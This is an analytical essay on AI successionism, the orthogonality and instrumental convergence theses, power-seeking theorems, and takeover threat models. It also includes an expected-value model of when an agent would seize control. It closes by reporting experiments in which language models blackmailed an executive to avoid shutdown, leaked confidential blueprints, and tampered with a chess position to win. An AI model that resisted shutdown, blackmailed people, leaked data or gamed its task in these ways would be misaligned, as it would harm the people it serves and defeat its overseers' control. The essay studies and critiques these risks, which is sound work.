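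Existing people could object, however, because many of them want children and grandchildren more than almost anything else. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we do, such as cancer research, would also lose much of its point for us if we knew that no people would come after us. Shiller could answer that artificial heirs would carry on the work. They would be unlikely to need cancer research, but they might finish our mathematics and read our novels. The loss would then be smaller, though still very large for people who wanted children.

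His second assumption, that we could choose whatever traits we like in an artificial mind, is at least as doubtful. Doing so would require a complete solution to the alignment problem, and no one could correct a mistake once the people who could notice it were gone.

Others would use succession only as a last resort. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. If a worsening climate or an incurable virus brought extinction close anyway, they would build humanoid robots that learned our most important characteristics by imitating us, so that some of our value would outlast us. They take inspiration from *Klara and the Sun*, Kazuo Ishiguro's novel about a robot who studies a sick girl to take her place if she dies. Since people would disagree about which characteristics to hand on, Lavazza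 and Vilaça would let an algorithm help choose.

Lavazza and Vilaça borrow their argument about value from the philosopher Guy Kahane. On his view, a thing's importance depends on how much it contributes to the total value of its surroundings. If there is no life elsewhere, all the value in the universe may be on Earth, and our extinction could remove most of it. They suggest that even if there is life elsewhere, our knowledge and skills could be a gift to any extraterrestrials who come here.

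This plan works only for slow disasters. A sudden nuclear war would leave no time to build the robots, unless they were already in storage. A hostile superintelligence might also stop people from building them. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that enough successors might defeat it if they were ready in time. Otherwise, they suggest, the superintelligence could itself be a "super-successor", because humans created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother but had both good and bad descendants.

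The philosopher Alexandre Erler answers both points in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their article. A network of friendly machines strong enough to protect the successors from a hostile AI should also be strong enough to protect the humans, so there would be no need for successors. As for Cain, Erler thinks a rogue superintelligence would be unlikely to make a good heir. In the usual scenarios, it has no consciousness and pursues a goal people gave it, but in a way they never expected. It might, for example, infect everyone with cancer to find a cure as fast as possible. Its makers would have built it as a tool, with no reason to give it the qualities that make a human life worth preserving.

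Erler's reply is convincing against anyone who would accept whatever AI replaces us. It is less of a problem for Faggella, who wants people to decide what makes a good successor before they build one. However, the companies now developing AI are selling tools, and the method for building a very powerful tool is seldom the method for building a worthy successor.

### What if nobody is at home?

Lavazza and Vilaça want the heirs to be sentient or rational, so they allow for successors that think but feel nothing. Erler takes this possibility seriously. On one view of personal identity, a person survives as long as enough of their memories, beliefs and desires continue. If a machine could have these without any experience, then people might survive human extinction as unconscious machines. And if knowledge, achievement and friendship are good for us even when we don't feel them, this kind of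 survival might be good for us too.

Erler then imagines a woman who could live another fifty years as a kind of sleepwalker, aware of nothing, and in that time become a superb pianist and finish her novel. Neither she nor anyone else would ever consciously hear her play or read the novel. Few people would place much value on those years. For the same reason, he doubts that there is much value in a world of machines like AlphaZero, each advancing its own field with no conscious observer anywhere.

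Most successionists probably agree with him. Faggella's flame is a flame of consciousness, and a commenter on a post about successionism reports that Verdon, too, expects AI to be sentient and would be unhappy with a future without sentience. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine. Humanity could hand over the universe to beings that only talked as though they were conscious, and no conscious being would be left to notice the mistake.

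In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander also writes that he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a language model already run at once, but it isn't obvious whether they would form something more like a nation or a hive. He expects almost any machine to study physics, because physics is useful for almost any goal. Music may not be, so a successor could give it up.

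The precondition claim therefore applies here in a different form. A machine may be able to exceed us in ability without consciousness, individuality or a love of music, but it may need some of them for its takeover not to be a catastrophe.

### Greater ability and greater worth

The word "subsequently" in Faggella's definition makes moral value follow from capability, intelligence and the ability to survive. The ability to survive is the least promising basis of the three. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can survive decades of freezing, but few people think this makes them more valuable than a kitten.

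The case for intelligence is stronger. When worms were the cleverest animals on Earth, there was no love, humour or music, and most people would agree that life has become richer since. New abilities made new kinds of value possible, and anyone who thinks this stopped with humans has to explain why. A successor might have experiences as far beyond music as music is beyond whatever a worm enjoys.

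All of this may be true without showing that ability is what matters. Music is valuable largely because people enjoy it, and a program that composed better than Bach without hearing anything would not be worth more than he was just because its music was better. At most, intelligence adds value when it brings richer experiences or relationships. Even richer experiences would not clearly make a being more important, since a man who adores opera has no stronger claim to a hospital bed than one who finds it dull.

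Even people who want to maximise value and have no special attachment to humans have reason to be careful about replacing them. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* argues that our genes record billions of years of evidence about which traits allow living things to survive and prosper. A designer who does not know what all these traits are for may leave out something essential. A redesigned ant might be stronger and cleverer and still fail to keep a colony alive. A successionist can reply that evolution isn't a safe guardian either, since the great majority of species that ever lived are extinct. But evolution has tried a great many species, and there might be only one successor.

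Even if a successor would matter more than all of humanity, it wouldn't follow that anyone may replace people who object. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, although five lives are worth more than one. The patient may, however, choose to give up his own life for them. Similarly, the researcher on the balcony can accept his own death, but not the deaths of eight billion other people on their behalf.

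Voluntary extinction would need almost everyone to agree. If nine people in ten decided to have no children and leave the world to AI, the rest could keep having children, and in a few centuries there might be as many humans as before. Someone would have to stop them to guarantee extinction. Successionists who rule out coercion should therefore expect the successor to share the world with people for a very long time, which is closer to Sutton's idea of AIs as fellow citizens than to replacement.

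### Preferring one's own kind

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery rejects succession for a simpler reason. In *Why I am not a successionist*, she grants that a definition of moral value that required biological human beings would be hard to defend, but she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she does not think she has to prove that her relatives are better.

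This reply holds even if the successionists are right about everything else. A mother who learns that the child next door is cleverer and more affectionate than her own does not think of exchanging them. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar argument about imaginary aliens who were wiser and fairer than we are, and who concluded that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought the only question left for a human being who agreed with them would be which side he was on. In *Klara and the Sun*, Klara comes to believe that she could never have replaced the girl, because what was special about the girl was in the people who loved her, not inside the girl herself.

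Successionists have a good answer to this, which is that people have also preferred their own race and nation, often just as deeply. One commenter on Panickssery's post says that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. Even if a preference is natural, it doesn't follow that we should act on it. If digital minds one day have hopes and feelings, they could make the same complaint about us that other excluded groups have made, and they may be right.

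But the two sides are partly talking about different cases. Racism harms people who already exist, whereas a worthy successor doesn't exist yet. Deciding not to build it doesn't wrong it, just as a couple doesn't wrong the third child they decide not to have. Partiality toward humans is a good reason to keep humanity going, but it doesn't justify mistreating an AI that can suffer. Someone could consistently want people to survive and want any conscious machines to have legal rights.

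Panickssery would accept very gradual improvement of humanity, as long as each generation came from the one before and had its endorsement. She compares this with the evolution of apes into humans. She rejects something more like a troop of chimpanzees losing everything to llamas, even virtuous ones. In her example, the chimpanzees raise llamas for meat until the llamas become intelligent and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees, and take over the planet.

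Some of her readers looked for a compromise. One proposed giving people with ordinary attachments everything within a billion light years, and those with cosmic ambitions the rest. If another reader is right that we can reach about ten billion light years, the first group would keep only a thousandth of the reachable volume. In principle this ought to satisfy nearly everyone, because people would have more room than they could ever use and the successor would lose almost nothing. But a third reader objected that people with ordinary attachments do not want to risk everything they care about for a small chance of someone else's utopia. Once the successor was in charge, people would have no way to hold it to the bargain.

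Another reader thought that we might come to love an artificial successor as we love our grandchildren. That is quite possible, since people love adopted children as much as their own, and Sutton would say that we can likewise choose to regard AIs as our offspring. But the reader wanted to meet them first and feel the joy of watching a child play and learn, as adoptive parents usually can before they adopt. Faggella describes a successor so far beyond us that we might not be able to tell what it was doing, or whether it was enjoying itself.

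## Bostrom's paperclip maximiser and the argument from goals to danger

Successionists hope that a machine which replaces us will be worth more than we are. Bostrom, himself a transhumanist, described a machine that would replace us but have almost no value. His example led to the best argument for the claim that superhuman machines must threaten people, although the argument assumes much more about the machine than superhuman ability.

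### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first uses paperclips to show that a machine need not have human motives. A superintelligence's only goal might be to serve humanity, with no desire to free itself. Or its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it might resist any attempt to change this. Later in the paper, he imagines well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake when they design a superintelligence's goals, and so create a machine that turns first the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

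People die because they live where the machine wants to build, not because it hates them. As a superintelligence, it would know that its makers had wanted something else. But its goal is to make paperclips, and that knowledge only helps it predict how they will try to stop it.

People are unlikely to ask for unlimited paperclips, but more sensible goals could lead to the same outcome. A machine whose goal was to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would also have reason to turn the whole planet into computers.

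Despite the danger, Bostrom thought in 2003 that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible. He wanted them to build a friendly one, which he expected to help with disease, poverty and other dangers, including weapons based on nanotechnology. He argued that it would stay friendly because someone who really cares about you does not want to become someone who would hurt you.

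### Any goal with any intelligence

Nine years later, Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) developed the example into an argument with two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to get things done. A doctor and a poisoner, for example, may know the same pharmacology and use it equally well.

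The word "almost" allows for some odd exceptions. A very simple system could not store a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to separate intelligence from good sense. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, and Bostrom does not dispute that. But the man could still plan brilliantly around it, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

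The orthogonality thesis is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a superintelligence would be kind because it was so clever, but it does not show that an unkind one is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people who defend the modest claim that intelligence and bad goals can go together, then use it to suggest that hostile AI is probable. The criticism is fair, because we need a further reason to expect hostile AI, just as we would need one to expect a baker to put arsenic in the bread.

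Bostrom also thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cared only about the digits of pi than one that cared about human welfare. This was plausible as long as programmers had to write out the goal, because a short program can define pi but nobody knows how to write one that defines welfare. It is less obviously true of systems that learn from human writing, which contains a great deal about kindness and very little that favours making unlimited paperclips.

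### From a chess robot to almost any agent

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro anticipated the other thesis. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot will be dangerous unless its makers design it very carefully. Otherwise, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives his reasoning that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off.

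The nephew is right about a robot that wants to play chess in the future and understands that people can turn it off. Most chess programs are not like this. AlphaZero can only choose moves, and it would keep choosing them while someone went to turn it off.

Omohundro expected more advanced systems to become the kind of agent his argument requires. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, he describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could travel in circles for ever, paying for every ticket. Omohundro thinks a system that can improve itself will find and remove such inconsistencies. He expects it to end up acting as though it had a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and chose whatever brings the highest number on average.

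Bostrom is more cautious about a similar argument. He accepts that an agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but says that an agent that never bets has little reason to put effort into making all its beliefs consistent.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is a more careful version of Omohundro's claim. He argues that some things would help an agent reach almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. The first of the five he lists is survival, because an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal. The second is keeping the same goal, because an agent whose goal changes will stop working towards the original one. The others are greater intelligence, which improves its decisions; better technology, which lets it get more out of what it has; and more resources, which give it more to work with.

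He gives exceptions to most of these. A sea squirt swims as a larva until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An agent might also change its own goals so that others will trust it. For example, it might come to value keeping promises for its own sake, and let its partners check that it does.

A modest goal does not always prevent the problem. Suppose a machine's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and it makes them. It could still use more resources to count them again and again. Each check would make it only very slightly more certain, but it would keep going if there were no penalty for using resources and it had no better use for them. A small penalty for each check would be enough to make it stop.

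### What the argument needs

Together, the two theses support an argument that a particular superhuman machine would be dangerous:

1. The machine is much better than people at finding ways to reach its goals.
2. Its goals differ from ours.
3. More resources, and freedom from human interference, would help it to reach those goals.
4. It has an opportunity to take them, and taking them would serve its goals better than cooperating with us.
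5. Therefore it will take them, and people will suffer for it.

Only the first premise is about whether the machine is superhuman. The second and third are about its goals, and the fourth is about its situation. The orthogonality thesis implies that the second could be true, and instrumental convergence supports the third. Neither thesis is very relevant to the fourth, which depends on what the machine can reach, who is watching it, and what it gains by behaving well.

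A small calculation shows how these fit together. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of whatever it wants by cooperating with people. If it tries to seize control, it gets 100 units with probability $p$ and nothing if it fails. On average, trying is worth $100p$, so it pays when

$$100p > 10, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.1$$

An agent will cooperate if its chance of successfully taking control is 5%, but not if it is 20%. More generally, it will try to take control only if its chance of success is greater than the value of cooperating divided by the value of control.

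| Value of control to the agent | Chance of success at which trying starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 10 or less | Never |

Capability mostly affects $p$, because a cleverer agent is more likely to succeed. Goals determine the numbers in the left column. If control would bring the agent no more than the 10 units it already gets, it gains nothing by trying to take control, even if it is certain to win. A machine that wants to finish translating a novel might be like this, since ruling the world wouldn't improve the translation much.

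People can also change the figures. If cooperating brought the agent 50 units, it would need a better than even chance of success before it turned on us. The agent also has less reason to gamble if each extra unit satisfies it less than the one before. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of what it gets, the chance of success it needs rises from 10% to about 32%.

The calculation is also why good behaviour can be poor evidence of a machine's goals. Bostrom imagines a machine that cares only about the digits of pi and cooperates with people because this gets it more digits. Its goal would stay the same, but it would cooperate only until it expected to calculate more digits by destroying the human species, when its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

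### Three cases in four

Bostrom and Omohundro argued for instrumental convergence in words. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The idea behind the proof is simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a household robot can end up switched off, in the kitchen, in the garden or in the garage. If it lets someone switch it off, it stays off. Otherwise, it can choose any of the other three outcomes. If we give it preferences by ranking the four outcomes at random, there are 24 possible rankings. Being off comes first in six of them, and one of the three places comes first in the other eighteen. Staying on is therefore best in three cases out of four, because it leaves more outcomes open, even though nobody gave the robot a fear of death.

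Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent making a series of choices. The model lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a score. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

The proof swaps rewards between states. If a reward function makes it best for the robot to be off, exchanging the scores for "off" and "kitchen" makes the kitchen best, so the robot should stay on. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on. In the example, the reward functions that favour the garden or the garage are left over. The proof makes no assumption about which reward functions are likely. For any reward function, at least half of its rearrangements favour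 keeping the larger set of outcomes available.

They also define power. An agent has a lot of power in a state if it could do well from there on many different reward functions. Formally, the power of a state $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s, \gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from $s$ onwards if its reward function is $R$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives later rewards compared with immediate ones. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent cannot change it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result on a sensible scale. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single state has a power of 1/2. An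 agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. The researchers keep the game's rules but remove its usual scoring. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in one final screen, but a living player can still reach thousands of other arrangements of the game. Under most ways of scoring those arrangements, a player who cares about the long run should avoid the ghosts.

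They conclude that if a highly intelligent agent of this kind began to misbehave, its designers might be unable to switch it off, because it would generally stop them if it physically could. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that care enough about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The theorems cover only optimal agents in finite worlds that they can observe completely, and real systems rarely choose optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect the system towards different outcomes.

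An agent's preference for keeping options open also depends on how much it cares about the future. In Turner and colleagues' simple example, an agent that cares only about its next step is as likely to choose the path with fewer options as the path with more.

But the most important limitation is that "most" in the theorems refers to a count of possible reward functions, and companies do not choose reward functions at random. Most ways of arranging letters on a page produce gibberish, but most pages in a library make sense because somebody chose the letters. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

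### Gallow on random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that random desires would produce much danger. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he thinks it is fair to suspect that a system trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task than anything else it might have wanted. For the sake of argument, though, he assumes that the desires of an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, are completely random. Before we know anything about her, we have no reason to expect her to like one possible future more than another, and learning how much she likes one future doesn't help us predict how much she likes another.

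Gallow then proves that, for any two actions Sia might take in a single decision, she is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one is to wipe out humanity and the other is to make a cup of tea. He finds three rather weak biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions whose results she can predict. In one illustration with three options, she has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable. She also tends to preserve her desires, and to choose actions that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. Survival might even be the less predictable option, since a new superintelligence could change the world in ways she did not foresee.

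This is consistent with the household robot example. The robot is equally likely to prefer being off or being in the kitchen, and the same is true if the kitchen is replaced by the garden or the garage. It prefers staying on three times in four because staying on keeps all three places available, which is an example of Gallow's third bias. In an online exchange, Gallow told a reader that an early step leading to more choices has an advantage because more plans include it, but a disadvantage because its results are harder to predict. He had no idea which effect would be stronger in the reader's example.

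Gallow also questions how the robot's outcomes were counted. After the robot is switched off, the kitchen may be clean or filthy, and the family may buy a better robot. If the robot cares about all of this, "off" covers many outcomes, and the three-to-one ratio no longer holds. He notes that Turner and colleagues, among others, assume worlds that leave out such details.

Gallow also objects, without relying on random desires, that an agent won't necessarily pursue something that would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad makes the same distinction between usefulness and pursuit in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. One of Gallow's examples is a machine that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Resources might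 be useful to it in some sense, but stopping to acquire them would delay the milk.

Defenders of Bostrom reply that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligence very little. Bostrom argued, for example, that a machine with mature technology could colonise much of the universe by launching one probe that copies itself. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the cost low is already assuming something about Sia's desires. Gallow is right about desires in general, but a machine that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips would count very few things as costs. The argument is much stronger for goals of that kind than for goals chosen at random, and much weaker for goals like fetching milk.

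So the goals companies give their machines matter a great deal, and there is some reason for concern. People will pay more for an agent that can run a business for ten years than for one that can fetch milk, and a business can nearly always use more money.

Even the tendency to preserve goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose writers include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal no longer wants what it has stopped pursuing. This may be right about what counts as irrational, but it is less reassuring about what a machine would do. A machine that chose its actions by predicting how many paperclips would result would predict fewer if its goal changed, so it would avoid the change.

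### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for danger uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They say the premise that a superintelligence would escape human control assumes general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The premise that it could have any goal assumes instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at reaching goals that somebody else has set. If the two premises are about different things, the conclusion that superintelligence is dangerous does not follow from them.

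Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. A system with only the soldier's kind of intelligence would be like today's Go programs, which never look beyond the board. A system that could look beyond it, and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, would have something of the general's kind. They ask why such a system's reasoning would stop there. They imagine an improved Go program that can work out that killing everyone would raise its chances of winning, but for some reason can't work out that some things are more important than winning at Go.

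The machine could probably work this out, in the sense of knowing that people think so. A con man knows that losing their savings hurts his victims, and he may understand their feelings better than their own children do, but he goes on because those feelings don't move him. The argument for danger also applies to a machine that can reflect on its goals. A paperclip maximiser could reflect on its goal for a century and still keep it, because giving it up would lead to fewer paperclips.

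When people revise their goals, they usually do so because of something else they care about. A man might give up gambling for his family or his health, but if he cared only about gambling, it is hard to see why he would stop. Müller and Cannon answer that people sometimes reach ethical insights and act on them, and that anyone who thinks a superintelligence would not do this needs to give an argument. They consider the possibility that it would know what was right but lack the motivation to do it, and think this also needs an argument.

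Müller and Cannon are right that the orthogonality thesis doesn't prove that a machine would keep a bad goal. But nobody has shown that it would give the goal up, and anyone thinking of building such a machine has to take both possibilities seriously. Müller and Cannon also accept that a highly capable machine with merely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

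### Would greater reason bring better morals?

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known reason to expect that a machine would give up a bad goal. He thought that morality comes from reason, so a more rational being will see more clearly what is right and be more strongly moved to do it. If he was right, we might expect machines to become morally better as they become more intelligent. David Hume denied that morality comes from reason. He thought that reason tells us how to get what we want, and that no belief moves us to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could have immoral values however intelligent it was. Chalmers discusses both views in his paper on the singularity.

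The orthogonality thesis fits well with Hume's view, but Bostrom argues that the thesis does not depend on that view. Even if moral beliefs can move people to act, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them. Or a machine might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral truths fully. Such a machine could still be very powerful, so the fact that it was not fully rational in Kant's sense would offer little reassurance.

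The history of clever people also gives the Kantian little support, since several commanders of the Nazi death squads in eastern Europe had doctorates. A Kantian can reply that these men reasoned badly about what they were doing. That may be true, but then a machine could also pass every test of intelligence we know how to set and still reason badly about what it was doing.

Moral convergence might not save us even if it happened. Some philosophers think people ought to give way to happier artificial beings. Müller and Cannon remark that there are arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse it. If one of those arguments were sound, a perfectly moral superintelligence would presumably find it. A Kantian who is confident that such a machine would protect us therefore needs to be confident that protecting us is morally right.

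### LeCun and Pinker on the wish to dominate

Other critics think the worry comes from imagining machines as people. The neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American in 2019 that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Humans evolved this drive because our ancestors lived in groups where high rank helped them survive and have children, a history machines do not share. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that intelligence alone does not make an agent want to conquer others.

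This is a good objection to a lot of films, and to Sam Altman's claim that humans and AI will fight because both want to be the dominant species. But Bostrom would agree with Pinker that being smart is not the same as wanting something, since that is close to the orthogonality thesis. He opens *The Superintelligent Will* by warning people not to read human passions into machines.

Bostrom's argument doesn't assume that a machine wants to dominate. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people file a tax return every year, not because they have a drive to do so, but because not filing would cause trouble. A machine could resist shutdown for the same kind of reason. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's switched off. The Pac-Man player that Turner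 and colleagues describe has no evolved instincts either.

In an online debate with Russell in 2019, LeCun replied that designers would have to be remarkably foolish to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that they could add new ones if it misbehaved. This is a better objection than the one about evolution because it is about what engineers will do. It works as long as the early mistakes are small and the machine lets people correct it. Both are likely with the coffee robot. If it pushes someone out of the way, its makers can change its program. They could not change the program of a machine that had already taken control, and a machine clever enough to foresee being changed might behave well until it had taken control.

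The appeal to evolution is also somewhat ironic, because a language model never had to compete for rank but learns from the writing of people whose ancestors did. It would not be surprising if it had picked up some human ambitions from that writing.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on what happens by default

If designers can choose a machine's goals, the argument is a good reason to choose them carefully, but not a reason to despair. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think designers can't choose them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill every human being. Gallow quotes an earlier prediction by Yudkowsky, from 2023, that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

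The paperclip example assumed that programmers would write a goal into the machine and might write the wrong one. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody writes goals into a modern AI system. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well in training, and many different goals could produce that behaviour.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes, and a taste for sweet things helped because the sweet food around them contained energy. Once people were clever enough, they invented sweeteners with no energy, as well as contraception. Someone who knew only what evolution selected for would never have guessed that we would want these things. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want things just as hard to guess from its training. They think very few of those things would be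 best achieved by keeping people alive and free, and that a machine much cleverer than us would find the opportunity to achieve them.

They also think we would get only one try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. They therefore want governments to agree to halt the development of more powerful AI worldwide.

The book supplies the premises that the threat claim lacks. If its argument is correct, any superhuman machine built with present methods will have goals that differ from ours, reasons to take what we need, and the ability to take it. The threat claim would still be wrong about the reason for the danger, which would come from how people make such machines, but this distinction would make little practical difference to the people at risk.

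Reviewers mostly criticised the book as overconfident. The philosopher William MacAskill objected to its analogy with evolution because developers, unlike evolution, can test a system in situations they choose, reward or discourage particular behaviour, and look inside the network. He also argued that a machine's goals could be imperfect without being catastrophic, just as most children do not become murderers even though their parents rarely pass on exactly the values they meant to.

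Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine Asterisk, argued that it depends on a sudden leap in capability that it hardly argues for. If machines improve gradually, people can study somewhat dangerous systems before they face extremely dangerous ones, so they will have many tries at making AI safe.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had already criticised a related argument in 2024, that machines will probably have bad goals because far more goals are bad than good. They point out that, among all the networks that fit a set of training examples, far more would fail on new examples than succeed. Yet the networks that training produces usually succeed, so counting the possibilities is a poor way to predict which one we will get.

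Yudkowsky and Soares argue that studying weaker systems may not show how stronger ones will behave, because the two are in different situations even if they have the same goals. In the earlier calculation, an agent with a 5% chance of seizing control cooperates, and it may pass every test its makers set. At 20% it stops cooperating. Its makers would have studied a machine with no reason to misbehave, and would first encounter one with a reason when it already had a substantial chance of seizing control.

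But this requires an agent that judges its chances well and hides its intentions completely. Real systems will make mistakes, and some will try something rash when their chances are poor, as a few models already have in experiments. Such failures would alert people to the danger and lead them to improve their safeguards. Developers can also look for bad goals directly, before a system acts on them. Whether they would find them in time is uncertain, but an analogy with sweeteners seems too weak to justify near-certainty that everyone will die. Calling the risk negligible would be almost as hard to justify, since nobody can yet say precisely what a large AI system wants, or whether "wants" is the right word.

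### The same ability with different goals

Suppose the argument works for some machines. Two equally able agents each get 10 units of what they want by cooperating, but control is worth 1,000 units to the first and 8 to the second. When both have a one in a thousand chance of seizing control, neither tries, and nobody can tell them apart. Engineers then make both far more capable, and their chances rise to 90%. The first agent now has good reason to try and is likely to succeed, while the second still gains more by cooperating. Greater ability makes the second agent better at its work but no more dangerous to the people it works for, unless one of them gives it a different goal.

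The argument applies only to machines that have goals. The danger depends on what those goals are, and greater capability makes bad goals more dangerous. An incompetent paperclip maximiser would be a nuisance, but a superhuman one could wipe out humanity, and its builders would have no second chance to check its goals.

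## The blackmail experiments and the Hugging Face break-in: what made capable systems do harm

Chess programs such as AlphaZero have superhuman ability at the game, but they have never threatened anyone. They lack nearly everything else that the argument from goals to danger requires.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, had language models play against a far stronger chess engine. Some of the models tried to win by tampering with the position instead of playing on from it. The engine just kept choosing moves. The models, though weaker at chess, could give commands to a computer and work out that there was more than one way to get a win recorded.

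The claim that superhuman machines must threaten people concerns machines that outperform us at far more than chess, and nobody can test such a machine yet. But general systems have now done harm, in experiments and in one case to a real company, and we can ask whether their abilities, goals or opportunities led to it.

### One model in four situations

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, June 2025) tested 16 language models from several companies. Each model played Alex, an assistant that could read all of a fictional company's email and send messages without anyone's approval. In the main scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Alex down that afternoon. The model had no instructions to use the affair against him.

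The researchers varied whether the company was about to replace the model and whether the company's new strategy conflicted with a goal in the model's instructions, such as serving American interests. To test a conflict of goals alone, they used a different scenario, in which a supposed rival company that shared the model's goal asked it for confidential military blueprints. The table gives the results for six of the models, out of 100 runs each.

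| Model | Threat and conflict: blackmail | Threat only: blackmail | Conflict only: leaking | Neither: blackmail or leaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

With neither a threat nor a conflict, the only lapse by any of the 16 models was a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick.

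Each row shows the same model under different conditions. Claude Opus 4 was therefore just as capable when it never blackmailed anyone as when it did so in 96% of runs. It could read about the affair and send email either way, but the threat and the conflict of goals gave it a reason to use blackmail. Capability still matters, because a model too weak to understand the emails would presumably have scored zero in every column. But among the 16 models, newer ones did not always behave worse. With both a threat and a conflict, Claude Sonnet 3.6 resorted to blackmail in 87% of runs, and its successor in 65%.

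GPT-4.1 leaked the blueprints nearly every time to serve its goal, but never blackmailed anyone merely to avoid replacement. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, since survival is supposed to matter only as a means to a goal. Claude Opus 4 fits the theory less well, because the emails in the threat-only condition said that the new system had the same priorities and would perform better, so an agent that cared only about those priorities should have welcomed its replacement. Some models doubted the emails, while others went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical". Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes, one of which may be that the models learned from human writing, in which characters who are about to die usually resist.

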